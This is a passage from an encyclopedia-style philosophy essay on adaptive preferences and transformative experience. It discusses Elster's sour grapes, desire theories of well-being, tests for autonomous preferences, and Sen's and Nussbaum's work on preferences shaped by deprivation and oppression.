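# Adaptive preferences, transformative experience and the authority of changed preferences

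## Preferences, where they come from and when they count

What people want depends partly on what they can get, how they were raised and what they have lived through. An adaptive preference is one that a person has because of which options are, or seem, available. A transformative experience teaches someone what it is like to have that experience, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes what they care about most. In both cases, philosophers disagree about how much weight a preference should carry, given where it came from or how it is about to change.

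The standard example of adaptation is the fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox fails to reach ripe grapes high on a vine and goes away saying that they are too green to eat. He no longer wants them. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to pose a puzzle for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. Keeping the fox out of the vineyard deprives him of nothing he wants, but he stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he would never have them.

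Suppose a person deciding whether to have a child now ranks her work and her free evenings above family life, but expects that as a parent she would gladly put the child first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes parenthood as the philosopher L. A. Paul's central case of a transformative experience, because nobody can know beforehand what it will be like and because it tends to reorganize a parent's core preferences around the child.

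The fox's preference has already changed, and the question is how he and everyone else should treat the new one. Nobody faults the prospective parent's preferences, but she must use them to choose a life in which she will have different ones. A solution to the fox's problem may not help her. Even if everyone agreed to disregard his indifference to grapes because the height of the vine produced it, she would have no guidance, since there may be nothing wrong with what she cares about now or with what she would care about later.

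### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, based on what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, meaning that they belong to somebody, and comparative. A desire, by contrast, is for a single thing, such as grapes.

A preference is adaptive only if the person's ranking of the options has changed, which is easy to forget. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) gives the example of a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent for composing and takes up philosophy. If she still ranks composing first, she is simply taking the best option left. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, so that she would choose it even if she could become a great composer. Similarly,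 a fox who looks for other food while admitting that the grapes look delicious has not adapted its preferences. Some authors use "adaptive preference" more narrowly, for preferences that are also bad for the person or that injustice has caused.

The word "desire" is also ambiguous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. A parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby wants to get up in the first, behavioural sense, but probably not in the second.

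People also have second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or to act on. A smoker who craves a cigarette, for example, may wish to be free of the craving. Autonomy means governing one's life by preferences that are one's own. Theories of autonomy differ mainly over what makes a preference one's own, and some hold that this depends mainly on second-order desires. The authority of a preference is the weight it has as a reason, for the person or for others, to act on it. A preference can have more authority for one purpose than for another. A patient's refusal of treatment might bind her doctor completely and still be poor evidence of what would be good for her.

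If a preference lost its authority whenever something outside the person had produced it, hardly any preferences would have any. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew lists some everyday sources: people copy others without much thought, or they choose between two things they like equally and afterwards find reasons to prefer the one they took. Many other preferences come from parents and habit.

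Some theorists deny that basic preferences change and attribute every apparent change to new beliefs or circumstances. If they were right, the prospective parent would have an easier problem, because having a child would only teach her what she had cared about all along. But people who lose a childhood taste for some food do not seem to have learned anything about the food. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences adds that self-restraint makes little sense unless people's motives can really change, since it is partly meant to shape what they will want later.

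### Welfare as getting what one wants

On the preference-satisfaction view of welfare, which philosophers usually call the desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that economists had a practical reason to adopt this view, because pleasure and pain are hard to measure, whereas choices are observable and can reveal what people prefer. John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes in *Desire-fulfillment theory*, defended it on principle, writing that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." The view also explains why many people are reluctant to plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what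 she wants if the machine only makes her seem to write one.

Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces, every morning, a strong desire for another dose, which is free and always available. If welfare is the running total of satisfied desires, as the simplest desire theory holds, the addict's life goes very well. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids this result, since most people would rather not be addicts. But it does not resolve the case of an orphan who began training as a monk in early childhood. When he gets the chance to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he has no conception of either life and decides to stay, though he might well have been better off outside. Many desire theorists therefore adopt an informed version, on which the best life is the one a person would want if she knew the relevant facts.

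If the fox is indifferent to the grapes only because he falsely believes they are sour, he will want them again once he learns they are sweet. But if his taste itself has changed, he can know everything about the grapes and still not want them. The prospective parent is in a harder position, because each of her two rankings might survive full information. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes an especially stark case, in which someone will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she stays single. Her preferences are supposed to set the standard for how well she is doing, but they change depending on what she chooses.

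A deeper problem is that people can come to have satisfied desires by changing either the world or the desires, and the simple view gives no reason to prefer one over the other. *The Desire Machine* (Forrester 2024) describes an extreme case, in which minor neurosurgery makes a patient desire everything that actually happens. The surgery adjusts all her desires to the world, as the fox adjusted his desire for the grapes. She has no frustrated desires, but she also has no reason to do anything, so she sinks into lethargy. Measured by satisfied desires, she could not be better off, yet most people would call the outcome a disaster.

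A defender of the view might try to rule out the machine by judging every change of desire against the desires that came before it. The patient should then refuse surgery, because afterward she will no longer pursue what she wants now. Forrester objects that this standard condemns almost all change. Adults no longer pursue most of what they wanted as children, and few think growing up was a mistake. Judging by the later desires also goes wrong, because it favors whichever desires are easier to satisfy. Someone who could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to do woodworking should then pick woodworking. By the same reasoning, the ideal desire is one that the world has already satisfied, which again favors the surgery.

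Forrester also doubts that a change is acceptable when the new desires are a coherent extension of the old, since an adult's desires are not a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. Even if coherence gave the patient a reason to avoid the operation, it would not show that her life goes worse afterward. Forrester instead weights each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how worthwhile its object is for that person to desire. Wanting every injustice that occurs is not fitting, so the patient's satisfaction counts for little. This gives the right answer, but it relies on a standard that does not depend on what the person actually wants, which Harsanyi had excluded.

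Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that the view does not need rescuing. He considers ill-informed, irrational and artificially aroused desires, among others, and concludes that each kind is either not defective or defective in a way the theory can accommodate. The most natural way to accommodate a bad desire is to say that satisfying it does the person some good but more harm, because it frustrates her other desires. That works well for ordinary addictions. It works less well for the desire machine, where the operation leaves no other desires to frustrate, so a defender of the simple theory seems bound to say that the patient's life goes very well.

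Stricter tests for which desires count also carry a political risk. In *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, Qizilbash connects them with the worry that governments will use them to override what people actually want. The worry is fair, but it depends on moving from "this would be better for her" to "others may impose it on her". The encyclopedia's entry on well-being notes that no theory of well-being has direct moral implications. Someone could therefore hold a very demanding view of the good life and still believe that nobody may force it on anyone.

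### Welfare, ownership and deference

That further step is easy to miss because the word "preference" appears in several arguments at once. At least three questions need separate answers.

- **Welfare:** does satisfying the preference make the person better off?
- **Ownership:** is the preference the person's own?
- **Deference:** must other people go along with it?

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, draws a related distinction between using preferences to measure well-being, to make group decisions, and to support a presumption against interference. He leaves open whether a preference that is unsuitable for one of these uses must be unsuitable for the others. Enoch similarly distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has autonomy as "nonalienation" when her own deep commitments settle a matter, and autonomy as "sovereignty"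 when she has the final say on it. The two usually go together, but a friend who stops a weak-willed person from breaking her own resolution may bring her life closer to her commitments while denying her the final say.

One of Pettigrew's cases in the Blog of the APA shows how the answers can differ. A patient has an illness that will leave her physically incapacitated, often exhausted and unable to work. An experimental operation might cure her completely or kill her. She signs the consent form. Nobody has threatened her, but she grew up in a society whose films, schools and parents all taught that only a productive life has value, and that being productive means doing the kind of work her illness will prevent.

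If the operation succeeds, it is hard to deny that she is better off. The preference also seems to be her own, since she avows it and endorses it on reflection. But Pettigrew suggests that her consent is not completely effective and that a surgeon who proceeds does not act well. So a preference can be someone's own, and acting on it can benefit her, even though others have at best a qualified reason to defer to it.

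The verdict rests on intuition, and it puts the surgeon in an awkward position because refusing to operate also has a downside for the patient. Enoch would instead question whether the patient's preference is her own. He holds that preferences shaped by injustice towards a person are in an important sense not truly hers, however sincerely she endorses them. If the patient's upbringing wronged her in that way, her consent is in doubt because the preference behind it is not truly hers. The two philosophers could agree about what the surgeon should do but disagree about why.

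### Expected utility

Decision theory's standard rule for choices like the patient's is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how highly a person ranks it, which need not depend on how much pleasure it brings. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between these numbers matter. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

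Suppose the operation has a 70 per cent chance of curing her and a 30 per cent chance of killing her. She values a cure at 100 and death at 0. She values life with the untreated illness at only 20, because she thinks so little of a life without work. The operation scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 and declining it scores 20, so she should have the operation.

If she had grown up among people who thought a life without work could be a good one, she might have given the untreated illness 80. With the other numbers unchanged, she should then decline, since 80 is more than 70. The arithmetic is correct both times, but it starts from her preferences and can't settle which set of numbers she should use. The prospective parent faces the same problem, because having a child may change the numbers she used in deciding to have one.

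### Kinds of criteria

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of test for when a preference has authority.

An endorsement test gives a preference authority if the person, on reflection, approves of having it. A historical test depends on how she acquired the preference, and rules it out if, for example, manipulation or injustice produced it. A content test rules out some preferences because of what they are for, such as a preference for going hungry so that relatives who already have plenty can eat more. A social-setting test requires certain conditions around the person, such as relations with others that leave her real room to choose differently.

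Tests of endorsement and history are usually procedural, meaning they apply whatever the preference is for. Tests of content and social setting are substantive because they limit what an autonomous person can prefer, or the conditions in which she can be autonomous.

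## Sour grapes and deliberate character planning

Elster applies a historical test to the fox's preference, faulting it for the process that produced it. He set out this test in a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes*, and again in the book of the same name. In adaptive preference formation, as he defines it, a person's preferences shift unintentionally to fit the available options, because wanting what one cannot have is painful. Other people notice that they are frustrated, understand why, and deliberately adjust their wants to what is possible. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can leave a person fully autonomous.

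A runner might injure a knee so badly that she can never run again, and a year later prefer swimming. This preference could form in two ways. The "sour runner" does nothing to bring it about. Within weeks she finds running dull and punishing, and she tells friends that she was never very keen on it. The "planner" spends a miserable spring watching other people run, decides that she can't go on like this, joins a swimming club and works at noticing what is good about being in the water. She still thinks running is wonderful, but by the end of the year she would choose swimming even with two good knees.

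### The argument against utilitarianism

Elster drew the distinction for an argument about utilitarianism, which he illustrates with the Industrial Revolution. Before it, people are content and prefer their way of life to any industrial one. Afterward they have new wants, which have grown faster than the goods that might satisfy them. They would not go back, but they would prefer a fairer industrial society to the one they have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that total satisfaction was 100 in the old society and is 80 in the new one, where people would rate a return to the old life at 50 and the fairer society at 120.

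An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only people's rankings, cannot say which society is better, because people ranked the old one higher before the change and the new one higher after it. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, must say that industrialization was a mistake, since satisfaction fell from 100 to 80. Elster finds this unacceptable. In his account, people had emerged from resignation and begun to have wants of their own. He thinks that a large enough gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction, because otherwise a society could deal with its problems by handing out tranquillizers.

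Elster admits to a gap in the argument. People may have been frustrated because their expectations were inflated, and a utilitarian could then discount their disappointment as the product of a false belief. Elster replies that someone who correctly sees only a modest chance of getting ahead may still be acutely dissatisfied, but he says he is not fully confident in this reply.

Mongin (1991) objects in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that Elster's villagers have to rank industrial societies they have never seen, which assumes they can foresee the future. This objection weakens the argument against ordinal utilitarianism more than the argument against adding up satisfaction, which depends only on the satisfaction figures of 100 and 80. Both arguments assume that the villagers' old contentment was a kind of resignation and that their new wants were not,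 so Elster needs a way to tell resigned preferences from others.

### Neighbors of adaptation

Elster first distinguishes learning from getting used to something, with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A farm laborer prefers the countryside even though factories pay better, but after moving to the city he comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, his new preference should survive a move back to the farm. If he has only got used to the city, the preference should reverse when he returns. Elster gives extra weight to a preference based on acquaintance with both lives, but he thinks an ordinal utilitarian cannot use preferences that simply change with where the person lives. A cardinal utilitarian can still compare how satisfied the laborer would be in the city, with city tastes, and in the country, with country tastes.

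Under Elster's test of reversibility, the sour runner has adapted if she would soon love running again after a successful knee operation. The planner might well keep swimming after such an operation, because a year in the pool has taught her something about swimming. But a lasting change does not prove that someone has learned anything. Addiction can also change preferences permanently, and an addict who loses his supply still craves the drug, whereas the fox loses interest in grapes he cannot reach.

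In precommitment, people give up options because of what they want, rather than adjusting their wants to the options they have. Some couples, for example, marry partly so that a passing whim cannot separate them. Elster notes that the two processes can occur together, since a couple who made leaving difficult may later be content only because leaving is difficult. Mongin describes a soldier who uses adaptation for character planning by asking to go to the front in the hope that combat will make him braver. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content, but he thinks that subjects usually become content because they would find constant frustration unbearable.

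Counteradaptive preferences are wants for whatever one does not have. Elster's example is a person who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Mongin objects that this person can always take the trip, so his location changes but his options do not. Mongin suggests a better example is the grass that looks greener on the other side of the fence. Such preferences can be ruinous. Suppose someone has 1/2 unit of one good and 3/2 units of another, and always accepts a trade that brings more of whichever is scarcer. He trades down to 3/4 and 1/2, then to 1/4 and 3/4, then to 3/8 and 1/4. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after three he has less than a third of what he started with. Curing him would make him both freer and better off, whereas curing an adaptive preference may make a person freer but more miserable. Elster therefore thinks adaptation is the harder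 case for ethics.

Finally, a person can change a belief instead of a preference. Someone who misses a promotion may say that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is sour grapes in Elster's sense. The fable is ambiguous on this point, as Bovens (2021) shows in *Self-Management* by comparing versions. In the Roman poet Phaedrus's version, the fox calls the grapes unripe, so he has changed his belief about them. In a nineteenth-century English version, he says he has no taste for grapes. La Fontaine's fox adds that they are fit only for low-lives, which presents the same grapes less favourably. The sour runner could likewise decide that running wrecks everybody's knees, lose her taste for it, or dwell on the wet mornings she always knew about. Bovens thinks that people usually do a bit of each. Only the change of taste is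 a clear case of what Elster means, so Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, calls the title example slightly inaccurate.

### Four contrasts with character planning

Both runners come to prefer swimming because they cannot run, so Elster has to explain why only one of them has a problem. He distinguishes the two cases in several ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the cases differ but argues that Elster never identifies the difference.

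Elster at one point describes adaptation as a purely causal process and character planning as a conscious strategy. Colburn replies that planning has causes too, since planners are also subject to the laws of physics. The planner's misery that spring caused her to join the club, just as frustration caused the other woman to stop liking running.

Objecting to the sour runner's change because it was unconscious would sort the two women correctly, but the same objection would condemn many harmless preferences. People do not consciously make themselves hungry before wanting food, or cultivate a preference for sleep at the end of the day. Colburn thinks only a very austere ideal of autonomy could find fault with these preferences.

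Elster's third contrast is between drives and meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. The planner acts on a preference for having wants she can satisfy, while the sour runner has only an urge to be rid of her frustration. Colburn offers a counterexample in each direction. A wife's meta-preference for having only obedient desires may lead her to suppress, without noticing, her wish not to wash the dishes. And someone who is always very hungry may deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible, in which case a drive leads her to plan. Colburn adds that a meta-preference may itself be a case of sour grapes, for instance if the wife came to value obedience because her society offered independent women so little.

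The fourth contrast is that adaptation usually results in downgrading what is out of reach, while planning results in upgrading what is within reach. Elster also thinks that adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. He presents these as tendencies, so Colburn does not treat them as attempts at a definition. They fit the runner's case well. Suppose she originally rated running at 10 and swimming at 4. If she adapts through sour grapes, she lowers running to 2 and leaves swimming at 4, whereas if she plans, she leaves running at 10 and raises swimming to 12.

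Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory cannot express this difference, because its scales have no fixed zero. In both cases swimming scores 2 more than running, and in the theory it is meaningless to say that one pair of numbers is higher than the other. Elster needs to say this, because he holds that planning leaves a person better off than adaptation does, as 12 is better than 4. Comparison with a third activity would recover part of the difference. If the sour runner still likes sailing more than swimming, then her opinion of running has fallen and her opinion of swimming has not risen.

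Elster also tentatively proposes a formal condition for autonomous preferences. If someone strictly prefers x to y when one set of options is open, they should not strictly prefer y to x when another set is open. A preference may fade into indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but a complete reversal is a sign that the preferences are not autonomous. His example is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being a free civilian second and being a prisoner last.

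The condition explains what is disturbing about this man, but it is too strict for the runner. In both versions of the story, she switches completely from preferring running to preferring swimming. The planner could satisfy the condition only by stopping at indifference. Mongin finds the same problem in Elster's main example, because the people who lived through the Industrial Revolution also reversed their ranking of the old life and the new, and Elster wants to call that a gain in autonomy.

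Colburn thinks a circularity underlies these difficulties. Elster declines to define autonomy and treats it as whatever is left once desires produced by disreputable processes, such as adaptation, are removed. He therefore cannot explain what is wrong with adaptation by saying that it undermines autonomy.

### Hidden explanations

Colburn avoids the circularity by first defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. A person decides for herself only if she would judge her pursuits valuable on reflection and that reflection is independent. Independence rules out covert influence, by which Colburn means an explanation that would stop being the explanation if the person knew about it.

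He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience come out wanting ice cream. They would say they want it because it is delicious. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may still want ice cream, but they will explain the desire differently. Either they find their own reasons for wanting it, or they disown the desire and feel it as an unwelcome craving. They cannot go on sincerely wanting ice cream for its merits while believing that the frames are the only reason they want it.

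The fox also could not go on rejecting the grapes as sour if he knew that he thought them sour only because he couldn't reach them. Similarly, the sour runner says she prefers swimming because running is dull, but she would find it hard to keep this opinion if she realized that it came entirely from her injury. The planner can fully explain why her preference changed and still hold the new one. Hunger also survives being explained, since people who learn why they get hungry go on getting hungry for the same reason. So does the taste of the woman who teaches herself to like cheap food, although Colburn allows that something may still be wrong with her situation. Even a planner who asks an expert to change her desires by hidden methods is still planning, because she made the important decision openly.

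Colburn's test improves on a simple contrast between conscious and unconscious change, but it works best where the person has a mistaken story about the merits of what she lost. A change of taste need not come with any story. The sour runner might say, "I've gone off running, no doubt because of my knee, and I don't mind." Nothing is hidden from her now, and her preference survives. Colburn holds that adaptation is always covert, so he would have to say that she has not adapted in the relevant sense, even though the change happened without her awareness and fits Elster's description. That may be right, but it means that his test covers fewer cases of sour grapes than Elster had in mind. Colburn also acknowledges that his solution will not persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently.

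### Preferences and the reasons for them

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, offers another repair, which does not depend on how the preference was formed. He argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn summarizes the view, the fox changes his preference about particular grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes desirable. He still likes sweet, juicy fruit, and these grapes are sweet and juicy, so his low opinion of them does not fit his own standards.

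Suppose the runner always valued exercise for fresh air, speed and time alone. The sour runner still values it for these things, and running still provides more of them than swimming does, yet she ranks swimming higher. The planner has come to care about the rhythm of a long swim and the company at the club, so her new ranking follows from her new reasons. We can apply this test knowing only what a person now prefers and why, without knowing how she came to prefer it.

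According to Colburn, the philosopher David Zimmerman objects that Bovens is wrong to focus on the content of preferences and so overlooks important kinds of adaptation. Suppose the sour runner's frustration also makes her stop caring about speed, solitude and fresh air, still without her noticing. Her preferences and reasons now fit together perfectly, so Bovens's test can't distinguish her from the planner. It would be odd if her adaptation were objectionable when partial but acceptable once complete.

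*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens but locates the mistake in the changed reasons themselves. A car buyer with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. When the efficient car becomes unavailable, she decides that interiors matter more. Her commute hasn't changed, so she has no reason to change her mind about what matters in a car. She can sensibly buy the car with the elegant interior, because an option's feasibility is a fair consideration in an overall decision, but it has no bearing on how important fuel efficiency is.

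This objection applies to the thoroughly adapted runner. It doesn't apply to the planner, although she too cares about new things because she cannot run. Her injury gave her a reason to look for something else to love, but she never took it as a reason to think less of running. She discovered the merits of swimming by swimming. If she had talked herself into believing in them, the objection would apply to her too.

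Sandven (1999) argues in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* that adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve is compatible with autonomy and rationality. He blames Elster's contrary view on a defective conception of human experience and rationality, which he also finds in rational choice theory generally. As an objection about all adaptation, this is too sweeping, because Elster approves of deliberate character planning. They disagree about people who adapt without planning to, and many ordinary examples favor Sandven. Bovens describes a friend who always flew from New York to Boston until her company made her take the train. She might have got used to the train and grown to like it without planning to, and it would be strange to call her irrational. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, similarly counts many such preferences as fully rational.

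### Stoics and Buddhists

Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommend deliberately fitting one's desires to the world. Elster treats their training as character planning. Holton remarks in his preface that "the fox is no Buddhist", because the fox has only a blind drive, while a Buddhist has a second-order desire. The economist Serge Kolm, whom Elster quotes at the head of his chapter in *Sour grapes*, says the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if it did not depend on an illusion about the grapes. For Kolm, the real task is to expose the illusion in desire.

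Such training has causes, but it is conscious and serves a meta-preference, so it counts as character planning by Elster's second and third contrasts. The fourth is harder to apply, because someone who frees herself from craving in general may care less about both what she can have and what she can't, without valuing anything more. Elster's formal condition fits her much better than it fits the runner, because it permits indifference. A camp prisoner who is equally content to be captive or free, but would prefer either to being a guard, shows what Elster calls "a truly Stoic mastery of self."

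An adult who takes up the training knowing what it is for also passes Colburn's test, since nobody has to hide the explanation of her calm from her. If she has come to see craving itself as a source of suffering, her preferences fit her reasons, as Bovens requires. She also avoids the car buyer's mistake, because this reason applies equally to grapes she can reach and grapes she can't.

Elster still has reservations about character planning. He thinks happiness requires wanting somewhat more than one has, so a Buddhist who sees frustration only as a source of misery has the psychology wrong. In the preface to *Sour grapes*, he also withdraws some of his earlier enthusiasm for the idea that people can choose their characters. Some states, such as Mongin's examples of spontaneity and the absence of will, can't be reached by aiming at them directly. A person trying hard to want nothing evidently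 still has a strong desire to reach that state.

Isaiah Berlin worried that if freedom means being able to do what one wants, as in the Stoic ideal, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them to want less. Elster answers that conditioning is manipulation and does not produce autonomous wants, whereas people who deliberately reshape their own desires can be free in the Stoic sense. Zimmerman's worry, which Colburn also reports, is harder to answer because it involves no manipulator. In what Zimmerman calls self-abnegation, a person with drastically reduced options consciously sets out to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Zimmerman doubts that Elster can distinguish her from a character planner. Colburn claims only that planning can support autonomy, and grants that it does not always do so.

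Bovens gives the milder example of a badly underpaid worker who copes by developing simple tastes, when perhaps he should demand a raise. He may have done this as openly and coherently as the planner took up swimming, but his low pay, unlike her bad knee, could be fixed.

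## Desires shaped by oppression and deprivation

The fox wanted the grapes before he turned against them, and the runner loved running before she hurt her knee. Elster's account depends on this earlier desire, because he thinks frustration drives the change. But many deprived people have never wanted what they lack. A girl who grows up in a village where no woman has ever gone to school may reach adulthood without once wishing she could read. She has given nothing up and feels no frustration, so Elster's definition does not cover her, even though her case seems more troubling than the fox's.

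In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum credits Amartya Sen with bringing such people into the discussion. She describes his cases as broader than Elster's because they include lifelong habituation as well as abandoned desires, but narrower because they all concern basic goods such as food and health. Sen therefore does not object to a short man giving up his dream of playing professional basketball.

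### Contentment as evidence

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with life. Sen agrees that happiness is valuable, but if it were all that mattered, this person would be doing well, which Sen finds impossible to believe.

Satisfied desires are a poor measure of welfare, because people who expect disappointment learn to want less. Suppose one woman wants ten things and has six, while another wants only two and has both. The second woman is better off if we measure welfare by the share of desires satisfied, though she may only have learned not to want more. Some economists had doubted that anyone could compare different people's desires scientifically. Sen objects that even an accurate comparison would misrepresent how well those people live.

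Sen also separates desiring a thing from valuing it. Someone can value good health highly but have stopped desiring it because she sees no hope of getting it. Sen gives more weight to what she would value on "serious and fearless reflection". So he can distrust a deprived person's desires without overruling her values. This works less well for a girl who has never considered learning to read, since she may have no opinion about its value. Sen must then appeal to what she would think if she did consider it, or simply hold that literacy would be good for her.

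### The Singur survey

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) presents the results. Many widows and widowers rated their own health in the survey. According to Nussbaum, 45.6 per cent of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", against 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective answer.

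Widows in India tend to be especially short of food and medical care, so one would expect them to report worse health than widowers. Sen concludes that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction with it, and that utilitarians then treat these distorted reports as authoritative.

The figures support a narrower conclusion because they record only what people said about their health. The claim that the widows were really worse off rests on what is generally true of Indian widows. Part of the gap may also come from the men, since Nussbaum points out that people who are used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented once their carer has gone. Some widows may have felt ill but not wanted to tell an interviewer.

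A rating of one's own health is also a belief rather than a preference. A widow who believes she is well may still prefer health to illness as strongly as anyone. At most, her belief explains why she does not ask for a doctor.

Later research on self-reported health is mixed. Sen returned to the subject in an editorial, *Health*, which compared the United States with two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar. By people's own reports, the United States was the least healthy of the three and Bihar, which had poor health services, was the healthiest. But in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used large Indian household surveys and found that reported ill health varied with social and economic position much as one would expect if the reports were sound.

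Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, had a better test because they compared people's reports with their diagnostic test results. The reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease, which is a good reason not to plan health services from self-reports alone. This is weaker evidence of adaptation, since high blood pressure often has no symptoms and well-off people overlook it too.

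### Judging lives by what people can do

Sen proposes to judge a life by what the person is able to do and be. He calls the things a person manages to do or be "functionings". Examples are being well nourished, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame, which he takes from Adam Smith. A "capability" is the ability to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well fed.

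Sen thinks that counting people's possessions, the obvious alternative to measuring their satisfaction, is also a mistake. He imagines two poor men, one richer than the other. The richer man eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so his standard of living is lower. Social customs make a similar difference, since the clothes a person needs to avoid shame depend on what the neighbors wear.

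On this approach, an official assessing the widows of Singur would find out whether they had enough to eat and could get medical treatment. Their happiness would still count, but only as one good among several. One life is better than another if it has more of some valued functioning and no less of any other. But if one woman is better nourished and another better educated, the official needs some way to weigh nutrition against education.

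Adaptation can still cause problems for the capability approach, as Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. If a community votes on which capabilities matter, people brought up to expect little may leave important ones off the list. And if the aim is only to give people capabilities, anyone who turns down an available education seems to have made a free choice that others should respect. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that follows people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. Robeyns also quotes the development researcher David Clark, who found "only limited support" for the adaptation argument in the available evidence.

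Nussbaum deals with the voting problem by drawing up a list of central capabilities herself, as a basis for constitutional guarantees. Sen has always declined to endorse such a list, although Nussbaum notes that his examples of adaptation all involve goods that would be on it.

### Jayamma's wages

Jayamma, one of the Indian women whose lives Nussbaum describes, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. She did not protest. According to Nussbaum, her situation did not strike her as wrong, and she saw no point in getting upset about things that would never change.

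Nussbaum uses Jayamma's case to argue against subjective welfarism, her term for the view that all existing preferences count equally and that society should choose by adding them up. Because Jayamma has accepted her wages, this view gives no reason to raise them. Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, platonism, which holds that people's desires have no bearing on what is good, because it gives too little weight to what Jayamma herself thinks about changes to her life.

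Nussbaum does not object to all adaptation. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks she was right to give that up. Jayamma adjusted to what she could get in much the same way, but Nussbaum distinguishes the two cases because everyone has a right to fair treatment at work and nobody has a right to be a great soprano. Telling good adaptation from bad therefore requires an account of what people are entitled to, which Nussbaum thinks Elster lacks.

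She adds that unhappiness with one's situation is only the first step out of it. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years in a violent marriage. She always thought the violence was bad, but regarded it as part of a woman's lot, and only later came to believe her husband had been violating her rights. Jayamma had not taken even the first step, because she did not think her situation was bad.

Jayamma may not have an adaptive preference at all. She might have preferred equal pay all along and kept quiet because complaining was useless. Nussbaum also hesitates over whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse. But Nussbaum's argument against welfarism still holds, at least where officials infer preferences from behavior, because they will leave Jayamma's wages alone whether she is resigned or truly indifferent.

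Nussbaum's third example gives people's desires a larger role. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached them, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. Afterward they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they did not want to go back to their old way of life. Nussbaum treats such judgments as support for her list, though not as its foundation. When she asked what had changed most, the women answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now. Because they were answering a visitor, and as a group, their answer is open to some of the same doubts as the widows' answers in Singur. The women's protests to the local government are better evidence, because protesting takes effort.

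### Who gains from the desire

People can come to want less after a bad harvest without anyone intending it or profiting from it. But when women accept a subordinate place, men gain. John Stuart Mill, whom Nussbaum quotes, wrote in the nineteenth century that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used the whole of women's education to make them willing.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains how a woman's view of her own interests can keep her worse off. Members of a household gain by cooperating, but they also have to divide what they produce. Sen argues that three things tend to reduce a person's share:

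- She would be in a worse position if cooperation broke down, for example because she cannot read or has small children.
- She gives little weight to her own well-being when she thinks about her interests.
- The family regards her contribution as small, often because she brings in little money, however long she works.

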